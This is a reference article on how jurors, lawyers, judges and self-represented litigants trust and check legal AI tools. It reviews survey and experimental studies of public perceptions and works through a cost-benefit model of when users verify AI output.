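# Trust in legal AI used by jurors and by legal professionals, and the ability to check its output

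## What are these systems, who uses them, and what does it mean to trust one?

Legal AI is software that uses artificial intelligence to help people answer legal questions or decide legal cases. Lawyers use it to find precedents and draft documents. Judges in some countries see its estimates before they set bail or pass sentence, and people who cannot afford a lawyer ask public chatbots about their problems. Any output may be wrong, and a wrong one often looks just like a right one, so it matters who reads it. Many people intuitively think such software deserves more trust when a lawyer uses it than when a juror does, because a lawyer can question the answer. Inie (2024), in *What Motivates People to Trust 'AI' Systems?*, calls this reasoning the black box rationale.

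Not all legal software has this problem. In a rule-based system, a programmer writes "if-then" steps in advance, and a reviewer can in principle trace the path from input to output, as Sargeant explains in *Artificial intelligence & justice* (2026), a review of the evidence for the Nuffield Foundation. If such a system gives a wrong answer, somebody wrote a wrong rule or entered a wrong fact. In machine learning, developers give a program many examples, and the program extracts patterns from them and applies those patterns to new cases. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, do this with enormous amounts of text and produce new text. Systems that work from statistical patterns in data are probabilistic, and they can give wrong answers even when they work exactly as their makers intended.

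Software counts as legal decision support when it only informs a decision that a person still makes. It comes in at least four forms, which look quite different to users.

### Four kinds of tool

A legal research assistant takes a question in ordinary language and returns a few paragraphs with citations to cases and statutes. The commercial products search a legal database before they write, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search reduces hallucinations (invented or unsupported output) but does not eliminate them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites an evaluation of commercial tools, some of which their makers advertised as free of hallucinations, in which 17% to 33% of answers contained one, depending on the tool. For general-purpose models, the same paper gives a rate of 58% or more. Those models are now old, but *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) found no consistent fall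 in citation errors across eight generations of ChatGPT.

A citation can also be real but fail to support the claim it is cited for. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if its source supports it under the relevant jurisdiction, date, forum and stage of the case. A genuine decision fails that test if it comes from the wrong state or if a higher court has since overruled it, and the reader has to know some law to notice.

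A risk score contains much less information. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial, and in many places the judge receives a Public Safety Assessment. According to Utah Courts' *Utah Public Safety Assessment Frequently Asked Questions*, the assessment gives two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for committing a new crime, plus a flag for an elevated risk of violence. The scores are based on nine facts about the defendant's age, criminal history, current charge and past attendance at court. *About the Public Safety Assessment*, from APPR, which helps courts use the tool, explains that researchers chose the nine using about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions. The points table is public, so the defence can recalculate the scores. Nobody can check the forecast when the judge makes the decision, or at any later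 point if the judge keeps the defendant in jail. The scores don't come with a recommendation, and each jurisdiction draws up its own table that matches them to conditions of release.

Some courts go further and show the judge a suggested sentence. In Malaysia, a judge or magistrate enters the offender's age, nationality, occupation, marital status and criminal record, plus the quantity in drug cases, and the system returns a recommended range. The range is based on past sentences in comparable cases from Sabah and Sarawak, the two states on Borneo where the system started, even when the judge sits in Peninsular Malaysia (Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, *Malaysia*, 2026). The range is not binding. In China, the 206 System recommends applicable laws and sentencing guidelines to judges, and Xiao Baogong suggests penalties to prosecutors, who may ignore them (Oxford Institute of Technology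 and Justice, *China*, 2025). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note in *Man and machine* (2026) that tools that aid bail, sentencing and parole decisions have drawn particular concern about transparency and accountability.

A tool that reviews case files starts from documents instead of a question. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, describe one they designed with judges and attorneys of the Los Angeles Superior Court. It handles debt cases in which the defendant never responded and the company that bought the debt asks to win by default. The law requires, for example, that the company sued within four years of the last payment and that its papers show who bought the debt from whom. For each of seven requirements, the tool displays a recommendation, an explanation and the supporting passages, highlighted in the original PDF.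 It selects these passages before generating the explanation, so a reader can trace each statement to particular lines in the file.

### Who uses them, and what they have to check with

Judges and lawyers are the domain experts, people trained in the subject of the output. Both already use these tools. Sargeant reports that judges in England and Wales have had Microsoft's Copilot Chat since April 2025. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) cites an American survey in which more than 60% of the 112 federal judges who responded used at least one AI tool. An expert can look up a case in a professional database such as Westlaw and knows what to look for. Lawyers in a firm can ask colleagues, and in litigation they have an opponent with every reason to find their mistakes. A judge may hear argument from both sides. In a bail decision, the judge can typically also consider the facts of the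 case, the strength of the evidence and the defendant's ties to the community alongside the score.

Experts often lack time. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the research attorneys who review default judgments in Los Angeles spend four minutes on an average case. In that time, they have to verify more than a dozen statutory requirements in a file of about 55 pages, which leaves about four seconds per page. The law students who labelled such files for the researchers took about 14 minutes per file.

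A juror is a layperson, here meaning only a person without legal training. *Judgment by Peers* (Hans, Diamond and colleagues, 2024) defines a jury as a group of ordinary citizens, typically untrained in law, who decide a case collectively. Courts commonly forbid jurors to do their own research, but in deliberation jurors can exchange views and test each other's reading of the evidence. The tools described above were not designed for jurors, and in many Western systems jurors would have little use for a suggested sentence, because they give a verdict and take no part in sentencing. The Taipei Times (2020) drew this distinction between verdict and sentencing in its report on Taiwan's choice between a jury and the Japanese model.

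In Japan's mixed courts, six lay judges, selected at random from the electoral rolls (*Japan's Lay Judge System Marks 15 Years*), sit with three professional judges, and together they decide both guilt and sentence. The lay judges already use a simple statistical aid. *The Impact of Sentencing Decisions about Similar Cases and Others' Opinion* (Saeki and Watamura, 2014) describes how they look at graphs of the sentences in similar past cases while they deliberate. A lay judge who doesn't understand the graph can ask a professional judge to explain it, but the drawback is that the lay judge can also simply defer to the professional. England and Wales also have lay magistrates, volunteers without legal qualifications who take compulsory training and try cases themselves.

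Litigants without a lawyer have the fewest ways to check a chatbot's answers. Williams observes that for many of them a chatbot is the only help available. According to *Who Checks the Citations?*, free collections of case law lack complete official page numbers, which limits automated citation checks. These litigants also have no colleague to ask, and the judge may be the first trained person to test the answer. By May 2026 the United Kingdom had 64 recorded cases involving poor use of language models, 37 of which arose from litigants in person, the British term for people without a lawyer.

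### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

When these people say they "trust" or "distrust" the software, they can mean several different things. In 1995 the organisational researchers Mayer, Davis and Schoorman defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does, in the expectation that it will do something that matters to the person trusting, whether or not that person can monitor or control it. Inie quotes this definition, and much later work adopted it. By this definition, a lawyer who looks up every citation is checking the software more than trusting it. Williams likewise argues that verification takes the place of trust for lawyers because, unlike airline pilots, they can examine the output before relying on it.

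Mayer, Davis and Schoorman also listed three grounds on which people judge another party trustworthy. Ability is competence at the task, such as whether the research assistant finds the right cases. Integrity means following acceptable principles, including fairness and consistency. A fixed points table is consistent because two defendants with the same nine facts get the same score. Benevolence is goodwill towards the person who trusts. Software has none, so a user who considers benevolence must be judging the people behind it, such as the company that sells the research assistant or the court that commissioned the sentencing tool. A litigant might rate a chatbot's ability highly and still wonder whose interests the company serves.

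Trust is an attitude, while reliance is the behaviour of following a system's output when making a decision. The two often occur together, but Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. An attorney with only four minutes for 55 pages could easily be in that position. A questionnaire would record the attorney's low trust, but the reliance would show only in the attorney's decisions.

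Trustworthiness is a separate concept. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, found that researchers use the word both for an attribute of the system and for someone's impression of that attribute. Strictly, trustworthiness is the attribute, while the impression is perceived trustworthiness and can be badly wrong. The attribute also depends on the setting. A research tool that invents one citation in twenty may be tolerable in a firm where a colleague looks up every case, but dangerous for someone using it on their phone the day before a hearing.

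This is why it matters whose trust is in question. A user decides whether to depend on a tool for their own purposes. An onlooker forms a view of somebody else's use of it, as when a defendant watches a judge consult a risk score or a voter reads that jurors may get an AI adviser. The onlooker is judging both the tool and the person using it, and usually sees neither the output nor the checking. Inie's survey made a similar distinction by asking people which of two systems they would trust for their own use and, separately, which would give its users better output. Somebody could sensibly refuse to use a legal research tool but be content for a barrister to use it. The reverse is also possible for a person who trusts their own judgement more than other people's.

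### Appropriate reliance in numbers

Users do best when they follow correct output and reject incorrect output, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Williams treats it as two measurable rates: how often a user accepts correct output, and how often the user catches incorrect output. For example, suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a debt claim meets a legal requirement, and gets 80 of them right.

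| | User accepts | User rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 4 | 16 | 20 |

The user rejected 10 of the 80 right answers, so under-reliance is 10/80, or 12.5%. The user accepted 4 of the 20 wrong answers, so over-reliance is 4/20, or 20%. Since rejecting a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question yields the right one, the user ends with 70 + 16 = 86 correct decisions.

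Suppose a second user accepts all 100 answers. Under-reliance falls to zero, over-reliance rises to 100%, and 80 decisions are correct, but the user contributed nothing to that total. Raees and Papangelis state that accepting everything from an accurate system is mere compliance, even when the results look good.

The careful user's advantage also depends on how accurate the tool is. If the two rates stay the same and the AI is right 95 times in 100, the careful user rejects about 12 right answers while catching 4 wrong ones. That leaves about 87 correct decisions, compared with 95 for someone who accepts every answer. If the AI is right only 60 times in 100, the careful user still makes 84 or 85 correct decisions, while the compliant user makes 60. Checking of this quality lowers accuracy somewhat when the tool is good and raises it a lot when the tool is bad, so the user needs some idea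 of how good the tool is.

The table doesn't distinguish a user who spotted an error from one who already had the right answer in mind. To tell them apart, 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed had people decide first, then see the advice, then revise if they wished. The table also doesn't account for errors that can't be found by reading the output. Williams separates errors of commission, such as a fabricated citation or a misquoted source, from errors of omission, such as a controlling case that the draft never mentions. A reader can check errors of commission against the record, but nothing in the draft points to a missing case, so the only way to find it is to redo the research.

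### Legal expertise and statistical expertise

Legal training does not teach lawyers how to work out how often a tool fails and at which tasks, which is partly a statistical matter. When the people Inie surveyed wrote about expertise, they often meant knowledge of the subject, not of the technology. That is a natural way to think about a research assistant, because its errors are errors of law and a lawyer may recognise that a cited case concerns the wrong sort of contract. But a lawyer needs more than legal knowledge to decide how much checking the assistant needs. The American Bar Association advises lawyers to understand a tool's "capabilities and limitations", yet Williams finds no body of evidence on error rates for specific tasks from which they could learn them.

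The gap is wider with a risk score. A judge may know bail law thoroughly but have no idea what share of defendants with a score of 4 fail to appear in court, or how well a formula drawn from 300 jurisdictions fits the local one. A juror who works as an actuary would ask about both immediately. Some courts seek out laypeople for their expertise. Hans and colleagues mention that professional judges in Norway may appoint expert lay judges in complex cases of economic crime. Such a lay judge may understand an error rate better than anyone else on the bench.

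## Do people trust a legal AI more when a lawyer uses it than when a juror does?

In November and December 2023, Inie surveyed more than 450 members of the public from over 30 countries on almost exactly this comparison. Respondents read short pitches for sixteen imaginary AI products, arranged in eight pairs. The legal pair was Judy, a system for jurors, and JurisDecide, a system for legal professionals. For each pair, respondents chose which product they would trust more for their own use and which would produce better output for its users, and they could explain their choices in a text box.

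Respondents had only pitches of fewer than 80 words to go on, because the products didn't exist. Judy used thousands of transcripts and outcomes from similar past trials to inform jurors about the relevant law and precedent. JurisDecide processed precedent and case law to help lawyers make decisions during a trial. Each pitch came in four versions, and respondents saw one at random. In two of the versions, the products were chatbots, so jurors could discuss the case with Judy and lawyers could debate their own decisions with JurisDecide.

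One respondent, a man in England in his early twenties whom Inie lists as P191, explained that a lawyer interpreting JurisDecide's output could understand and fact-check it. A juror who knew nothing about the relevant law, he said, "wouldn't even know how to question the response of the AI". His argument is only about the person reading the output, so it would hold even if the two products generated identical text. He assumed that lawyers who can fact-check an answer also do so, which doesn't follow.

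Inie collected and read 3,099 written answers. The first 500 or so yielded about 80 codes, which are short labels such as "accuracy" or "risk of bias", and Inie grouped these into five lines of reasoning. One overlapped too much with the others to keep, which left four "rationales". Inie doesn't report how many people reasoned in each way, because the aim was to discover which reasons exist, and people often have reasons they don't write down. P191's answer is therefore good evidence of what the intuition consists of, but not of how common it is.

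### Four ways to reason about the same two products

P191's answer fits the black box rationale. Inie breaks each rationale down into a premise, a consequence and a set of evaluation factors, which are the things someone who reasons this way considers. Here the premise is that people shouldn't trust what they cannot question and explain. The consequence is that a system is more trustworthy where subject experts can evaluate its output. The evaluation factors are how explainable the system is, how transparent the system and its data are, and how much expertise its users have. A man in France came to a similar conclusion. He thought that decisions in justice must fit the individual, and that only professionals should use this kind of help.

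These factors are less alike than they first appear, because expertise belongs to the user, while explainability and transparency belong to the system. A lawyer can look up a citation without knowing how the program found it, but full documentation of the program wouldn't help a juror notice that a higher court had overruled the case. P191 cared only about the user, but some of the people Inie places under the same heading preferred whichever pitch had more information about how the product worked. Inie also points out that if only experts should use these systems, students shouldn't learn from them, since a learner can't yet tell a wrong answer from a right one. One woman in England raised this worry about an AI tutor.

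The human favouritism rationale is based on the premise that a system cannot perform as well as a human. The name comes from an experiment by Zhang and Gosline (2023), in which people rated a product more highly when they knew a human expert had helped to create it. In Inie's version, the human does not have to be an expert but must stay in control. This gives no reason to prefer JurisDecide, because jurors are as human as lawyers. A British man even used the rationale to argue for Judy, which he thought worked mainly from direct instructions. A respondent in Portugal would have preferred neither product and wanted justice left to people.

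Other respondents were cautious about AI in general. Inie calls this the OPSEC rationale, after "operations security", the practice of identifying threats and weak points and guarding against them. People who reason this way think about privacy, bias and how much damage a failure would do. One woman in the UK wrote "neither" in the text box and added that legal professionals should not use AI, so legal training did not make the software acceptable to her. Another person chose JurisDecide for a different reason from P191's, which was that AI that deals with a jury could skew the jury's decision. This concern is about how much harm an error would cause, so it would apply even to jurors who were good at spotting errors.

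The last rationale, "wicked world, tame computers", rests on the premise that many real problems are too messy for an algorithm to represent. But people who sort tasks this way often think computers beat humans at the tidier ones. A South African man in his late fifties thought a jury would benefit from as much objective help as it could get.

P191 and the South African respondent both start from the fact that jurors don't know the law. P191 thinks this makes the tool dangerous for jurors to use, while the South African respondent thinks it makes the tool useful. To choose between these views, one would have to know how often Judy is wrong and how well jurors do without it.

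Some answers gave unrelated reasons. One person thought the product would make lawyers' work easier. Another chose JurisDecide because they believed it did not use neural networks and so was probably more accurate. The version this person read had replaced "neural networks" with "weighted networks", a less familiar name for the same technique.

### What people chose

Inie doesn't report which product people picked, but a companion paper by Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, does. Its two studies, covering 954 people, tested whether human-like language makes people trust a product more. For example, one pitch mentioned Judy's "brain", while the plain version mentioned Judy's "CPU". Across all the products, human-like language made no significant difference.

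For each product, Inie and colleagues list how many people chose it when it was described in human-like terms and how many chose it when it was described plainly. They don't print the combined totals, so the sums and percentages below are this reference's own calculations.

| Question | Judy (for jurors) | JurisDecide (for lawyers) | JurisDecide's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust for own use, first study | 149 | 166 | 52.7% |
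| Trust for own use, second study | 152 | 153 | 50.2% |
| **Trust for own use, both** | **301** | **319** | **51.5%** |
| Better output, first study | 151 | 164 | 52.1% |
| Better output, second study | 162 | 140 | 46.4% |
| **Better output, both** | **313** | **304** | **49.3%** |

Neither total differs significantly from an even split. If the public were divided exactly in half, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 301 to 319 about 47% of the time, and one at least as large as 313 to 304 about 72% of the time. The sample is big enough to rule out a strong preference. For personal trust, the true share choosing JurisDecide, the lawyers' product, plausibly lies between about 47.5% and 55.5%, so the public may lean slightly towards it.

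The method could detect a preference. In the shopping pair, 500 people trusted the product that planned meals and bought groceries, and 125 trusted the one that restocked their wardrobe. If most people had felt as strongly about lawyers and jurors, the difference would have been obvious.

Inie and colleagues report one significant result for the legal pair. People seemed to prefer Judy in plain language and JurisDecide in human-like language. This is probably an accident of the design. Everybody saw one product in each style, but 346 people saw a plain Judy beside a human-like JurisDecide and only 274 saw the reverse. Within each group, the personal-trust choices were close to even. The first group split 173 to 173, and in the second, 128 chose Judy and 146 chose JurisDecide.

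An even split could mean that half the respondents agreed with P191 and the other half thought juries needed the help, or that most people had no view and just picked an answer. Some evidence supports the second explanation, since "random choice" and "no reason" are among the 30 most common codes that Inie and colleagues gave to the written answers. But those codes cover all eight pairs, so it isn't clear how many of these answers were about Judy and JurisDecide.

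### Problems with the comparison

The even split suggests that the public doesn't broadly share P191's intuition, but this evidence is weaker than it looks because neither question was exactly about that intuition.

For the first question, respondents had to imagine themselves as the user. Those without legal training could either pretend to be a lawyer or imagine using JurisDecide, a lawyer's tool, as themselves, with no expert to check its output. The second question avoids this difficulty by covering each product's users in general, but respondents had to judge which product gives better *output*. A lawyer who catches an invented case before filing improves the document that reaches the court, but not the software's output. P191 treated the tool and its user as a unit. Other respondents may have answered the question as written and compared the software.

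Respondents also had to choose one product or the other. The woman who thought that lawyers shouldn't use AI could say so only in the text box. Inie and colleagues found that picking the lesser of two evils was a common theme, and other surveys suggest that many people would have preferred to reject both legal products. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (Kieslich, Morosoli and colleagues, 2026) cites representative surveys from Germany and the Netherlands in which people considered AI in the legal system particularly risky and gave it low approval. In one, Germans rated 71 uses of AI and saw deciding legal cases as a high risk with limited benefit to society. The review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2018 American survey by the Pew Research Center in which 56% found it unacceptable to use risk scores for people up for parole and 42% found it acceptable.

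The eight pairs always appeared in the same order, which may have affected the answers. In Inie and colleagues' list, the legal pair comes straight after driverless vehicles and military drones. Thinking about drones over enemy waters might well have made people more alert to danger. This doesn't obviously favour either legal product, but it could have led respondents to think more about damage and less about who can check each product's output.

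A more serious problem is that Judy and JurisDecide differ in much more than their users. Judy learns from the transcripts and outcomes of trials, and its users decide the case. JurisDecide works with precedent and case law, and its users are lawyers, who face an opponent and must persuade a court. Someone might prefer JurisDecide because the stakes seem lower, or Judy because past trials seem like a better guide. The chatbot version of Judy also came with a promise that the court would openly disclose all use of it, while JurisDecide had no such promise. Inie and colleagues used the chatbot versions in their second study, where 53.6% of respondents thought Judy would give better output, compared with 47.9% in the first. A difference this size could be due to chance. If it is real, one possible reason is the promise of disclosure, which is unrelated to who the user is.

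Finally, the researchers recruited respondents from the general public through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Inie notes that Europe and South Africa are over-represented. The man who wanted more help for juries lives in South Africa, which abolished jury trials in 1969. The researchers didn't sort respondents by profession, so the survey can't show whether lawyers think they are better placed than jurors to use these systems.

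A cleaner experiment would change only the person using the tool and keep the tool, the task and the stakes the same. The closest studies always describe a judge and vary how much of the decision the judge leaves to AI.

### Does a judge's expertise reassure people?

Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025), in *Public Perceptions of Judges’ Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, recruited 1,800 people in the United States. Half read about a bail decision and half about a sentencing decision, and each half included roughly 300 Black, 300 Hispanic and 300 White participants. Each participant read one of three randomly assigned descriptions, in which the judge relied fully on their own expertise, consulted an AI tool but also took their own expertise into account, or relied fully on the AI tool.

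Participants then rated legitimacy (roughly, whether judges hold and use their authority rightfully) and procedural justice (whether the decision process is fair). They also went through a list of words, including "honesty", "procedure" and "biased", and picked the ones that matched what they had read. Each positive word added a point to the judge's score and each negative word subtracted one.

| Average rating | Expertise alone | AI with expertise | AI alone |
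|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.24 | 3.14 |
| Procedural justice (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.35 | 3.21 |
| Positive minus negative words | 7.20 | 5.59 | 1.41 |

All the differences within each row are statistically significant. The judge's expertise reassured people, closing more than half of the gap on every measure between a judge who used only AI and a judge who used none. But a judge who combined AI with their own expertise still scored lower than one who didn't use AI.

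The judge who combined the two scored only 0.08 points lower on legitimacy than the judge who used no AI, on a scale where individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.4. One likely reason for the small difference is that most of the legitimacy questions were about judges in general, such as whether they are fair and impartial, and a short story about one judge won't change many minds about that. The words referred to the decision participants had just read about, and there the gaps were far larger. The judge who relied on AI alone scored lower in sentencing (0.81) than in bail (2.08).

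The third judge was also a trained judge, which matters for P191's intuition because no layperson used the AI tool in this experiment. The descriptions differed in whether the judge applied any expertise, and people gave a much lower rating to the judge who did not. So a qualification alone doesn't reassure people very much. They seem to want the expert to contribute something. But even the second description didn't mention whether the judge had checked the AI's advice, so participants had to guess. Several participants commented that AI could guide a judge as long as the judge's own reasoning came first.

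The effect of AI on legitimacy ratings didn't differ significantly between Black, White and Hispanic participants. Fine and colleagues write that Black participants showed greater trust and perceived fairness in decisions made with AI. But Black participants gave higher legitimacy ratings overall (an average of 3.30, compared with 3.21 for White and 3.19 for Hispanic participants), including for the judge who used no AI, so their higher ratings are not evidence that they favored AI.

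On procedural justice the pattern did depend on race, and on the kind of decision as well:

| Procedural justice (1 to 5) | Black participants | Hispanic participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail, expertise alone | 3.48 | 3.36 | 3.38 |
| Bail, AI with expertise | 3.36 | 3.33 | 3.38 |
| Bail, AI alone | 3.09 | 3.21 | 3.15 |
| Sentencing, expertise alone | 3.59 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| Sentencing, AI with expertise | 3.32 | 3.37 | 3.37 |
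| Sentencing, AI alone | 3.49 | 3.09 | 3.21 |

Black participants stand out only in the last row, where a judge left a sentence entirely to AI. They rated this judge as fairer than the other groups did, and fairer than the judge who combined AI with expertise (3.49 against 3.32). Fine and colleagues suggest that people whose communities have suffered from biased courts may welcome AI as a limit on a judge's discretion. That would explain why Black participants rated AI alone above AI with expertise, but not why they gave their highest rating, 3.59, to the judge with full discretion and no AI. In bail cases, they gave the AI-only judge the lowest rating in the table. Each of these averages comes from about 100 people, and the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it much.

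*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* covers a 2024 American study in which Kim and Peng found a general aversion to AI judges, though members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of them more than the majority did. The study compared AI judges with human ones, so it doesn't show how either group feels about a human judge who uses AI.

Fine and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted AI tools in the justice system and how much they believed judges trusted them. Each extra point of trust that participants attributed to judges came with 0.38 points more trust of their own among White participants, and about 0.65 points more among Black participants. Fine and colleagues take this as a sign that endorsement by judges shapes public trust. But the experiment didn't vary how much the judges trusted AI, so it could equally be that people who like these tools assume that judges like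 them too.

### Earlier studies of human and machine judges

Most of the older research asked only whether people prefer a human judge or an algorithm, and they usually prefer the human. *Algorithms in the court* (Barysė and Sarel, 2023) describes an online experiment by Yalcin and colleagues that found more trust in human judges, and another by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach on policing, school admissions and refugees. In the second experiment, people rated a fully automated process as the least fair, but they also found a purely human process somewhat unfair. They gave the best rating to a process that combined automation with a lot of human involvement. This conflicts with the result for American judges, where the judge who used no AI did best, but both results may be right because the decisions were different.

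Barysė and Sarel asked 269 Lithuanians how much automation would best ensure a fair verdict at each of four stages of a judge's work. For gathering information, about 40% chose an intermediate level, in which a computer collects the material and highlights what is relevant. For analysing the information, choosing a decision and carrying it out, only 17% to 21% wanted that much, and a low level was the most popular. So people care what task the AI does, as well as who uses it. Judy and JurisDecide both supply information about the law, which may be partly why neither was trusted more than the other.

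*In AI We Trust?* (Ashoori and Weisz, 2019) found no significant difference in trustworthiness between decisions a human made with AI guidance and decisions the AI made alone. In the study, 320 people rated descriptions of a decision about a prison sentence and another about a meal plan. Each description combined seven features, including who made the final decision. On a scale from 1 to 4, trustworthiness averaged 2.3 with a human decision-maker and 2.2 without. Two other features clearly raised it. Trustworthiness rose from 2.1 to 2.4 when it was possible to examine how the AI had reached its recommendation, and from 2.0 to 2.4 when information about its training and testing was available.

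This supports only half of the black box rationale. People responded to how open the system was, but barely to whether a person with relevant expertise had the last word. The setting probably weakened the effect of expertise, because the expert was a judge in half of the descriptions and a chef in the other half, and participants had six other features to consider at the same time. In the later experiment with American judges, only the role of expertise varied, and it made a clear difference.

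### When the expert makes a mistake

If people accept AI because an expert endorses it, their trust may depend more on the expert than on the software. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 157 people in a simulated course-planning task (*Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*). A human adviser with AI support recommended courses to participants who often lacked the knowledge to verify the advice, much as a lawyer's client might. Participants trusted the adviser less after the adviser made errors, but they didn't trust the AI any more than before when it visibly corrected those errors.

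The same thing happened in medicine. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), participants watched an expert scan a patient for deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot. Some experts consulted only reference material, some had an AI that monitored the scan and stepped in when necessary, and some asked the AI for help. When the expert made errors, participants rated the expert lower on every measure, but their trust in the AI changed comparatively little.

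A client in the same position would probably judge the lawyer and pay little attention to the lawyer's software, so the first visible mistake can undo the reassurance an expert provides, and people may think no better of a good tool after watching it work. In both experiments, the AI caught the human's errors. P191 pictured a lawyer catching the AI's errors, and neither experiment tested how onlookers react to that.

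## Why should being able to check an answer matter?

P191 trusted lawyers with JurisDecide because they could fact-check its output. But a check only improves a decision if somebody carries it out and it catches something, and it takes time. Whether a sensible user would bother depends on five quantities:

- p, the chance that an output is wrong
- d, the chance that checking catches the error if there is one
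- c, the cost of checking one output
- L, the loss from accepting a wrong output
- r, the cost of redoing the work after catching an error

A user who accepts everything loses p·L per output on average. A user who checks everything pays c each time, pays r for each error they catch and still loses L for each error they miss. That comes to c + p·d·r + p·(1 − d)·L, which is less than p·L when

p·d·(L − r) > c

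The left side is the gain from checking. For simplicity, the formula assumes that a check never leads the user to reject a right answer and that the redone work is correct.

### A lawyer and a juror with the same tool

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a research tool is wrong 10% of the time, accepting a wrong answer means a loss of 100 units, and redoing the work means a loss of 2. A lawyer with a legal database catches 90% of errors, at a loss of 3 units per check. A juror has no sources and can only look for answers that sound odd or contradict what the judge said in court. This is slow, so each check means a loss of 10 units, and it catches only 20% of errors. The table shows accepted errors as a share of all outputs, right and wrong.

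| | Gain from checking | Cost of checking | Checks? | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer, p = 10% | 8.82 | 3 | Yes | 1% |
| Juror, p = 10% | 1.96 | 10 | No | 10% |
| Lawyer, p = 2% | 1.76 | 3 | No | 2% |
| Juror, p = 2% | 0.39 | 10 | No | 2% |

P191 is right about the 10% tool. Ten times as many errors get past the juror as past the legal professional, even though both use the same software. The juror is being reasonable, since checking would mean spending 10 to gain 1.96.

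Now suppose the developers improve the tool until it is wrong only 2% of the time. Checking is no longer worth the effort, so the lawyer stops. Accepted errors then double from 1% to 2%, and the lawyer, despite knowing the law, does no better than the juror.

The lawyer has a good reason to stop checking. With the old tool, checks, repairs and missed errors cost an average of 4.18 per output. With the new one, accepting everything costs 2, and checking everything would cost 3.24. More errors get through, but the lawyer is better off overall, provided that the lawyer bears the cost of those errors.

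The lawyer's break-even error rate is c divided by d·(L − r), or 3/88.2, which is about 3.4%. If the tool's error rate falls from slightly above this to slightly below it, the lawyer stops checking, and the share of outputs that are accepted errors rises from about 0.34% to about 3.4%. The juror's break-even rate is 51%, so the juror would only check a tool that was wrong more often than right.

Real users can also check a little or a lot. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models checking as a search in which each extra minute lowers the chance of having missed an error. In this model, a user who knows the error rate spends less time checking a better tool, by just enough to cancel out the improvement. The improvement therefore saves time but doesn't change the share of all outputs that end up as accepted errors, until the tool is so good that the user stops checking. Beyond that point,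 the share falls as the tool improves.

In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) let workers choose whether to use AI and how hard to check its output. They found that a small difference in ability can determine whether a worker does a task by hand or delegates it. Better AI can lower the quality of the work, because it leads people who are bad at checking to delegate more.

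Similarly, Harvard D3 reports that in an experiment, recruiters who knew their AI was only about 75% accurate outperformed those whose AI was about 85% accurate, because they spent more time on each application and learned the AI's weaknesses. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that as AI improves, the people overseeing it have more reason to delegate to it.

The quantities in the formula may also affect each other. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. If that applies to legal errors, d falls as the tool improves and errors become rarer, so checking helps less even if the lawyer keeps doing it. Expertise doesn't guarantee a high d either. Huang and colleagues applied their model to one expert clinician who diagnosed 38 cases with and without AI, and inferred that the clinician caught only about 9% of the AI's errors.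 The clinician worked about a third faster with the AI but got 15 cases right instead of 17.

### Finding out how often the tool is wrong

The lawyer in the example knows p, but real users have to estimate it. Lijo points out that this takes a long run of audits without an error. To be 95% confident that the tool's error rate is below the 3.4% break-even rate, the lawyer would need about 87 error-free outputs in a row, assuming the audits catch every error. In Lijo's own example, where the break-even rate is 0.85%, it takes 352.

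The juror can't run this test, because someone who misses four errors in five will often see a run of answers from a bad tool that all look correct. Being able to check therefore helps the lawyer both catch individual errors and judge how much checking the tool needs.

Underestimating how often an AI makes errors can lead a reviewer to check too little and miss them. Lijo had an AI reviewer check briefs, each containing nine figures, that another AI had drafted from company filings. When Lijo told the reviewer that the drafter made errors one-tenth as often as it did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief. A wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the reviewer had the true rate. The reviewer was software, so people may behave differently.

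### Do people weigh the costs?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this kind of cost-benefit reasoning on 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it could spot the mistake.

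In small and medium mazes, the highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares that is tedious to solve by hand, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. The same route written out as a list of directions ("left, up, right") was no better than no explanation. Over-reliance was also lower when people earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct maze. The highlighted route lowers c in the formula and the larger bonus raises L, and people responded to both. In one version, the highlighted route turned blue where it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero, though only 15 people saw that version.

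Mazes require no special training, so all of these people were able to check, which makes the result encouraging for jurors. The juror in the example doesn't check because checking costs 10 and catches only 20% of errors. Both numbers could change if the juror had the source in an easy-to-follow form.

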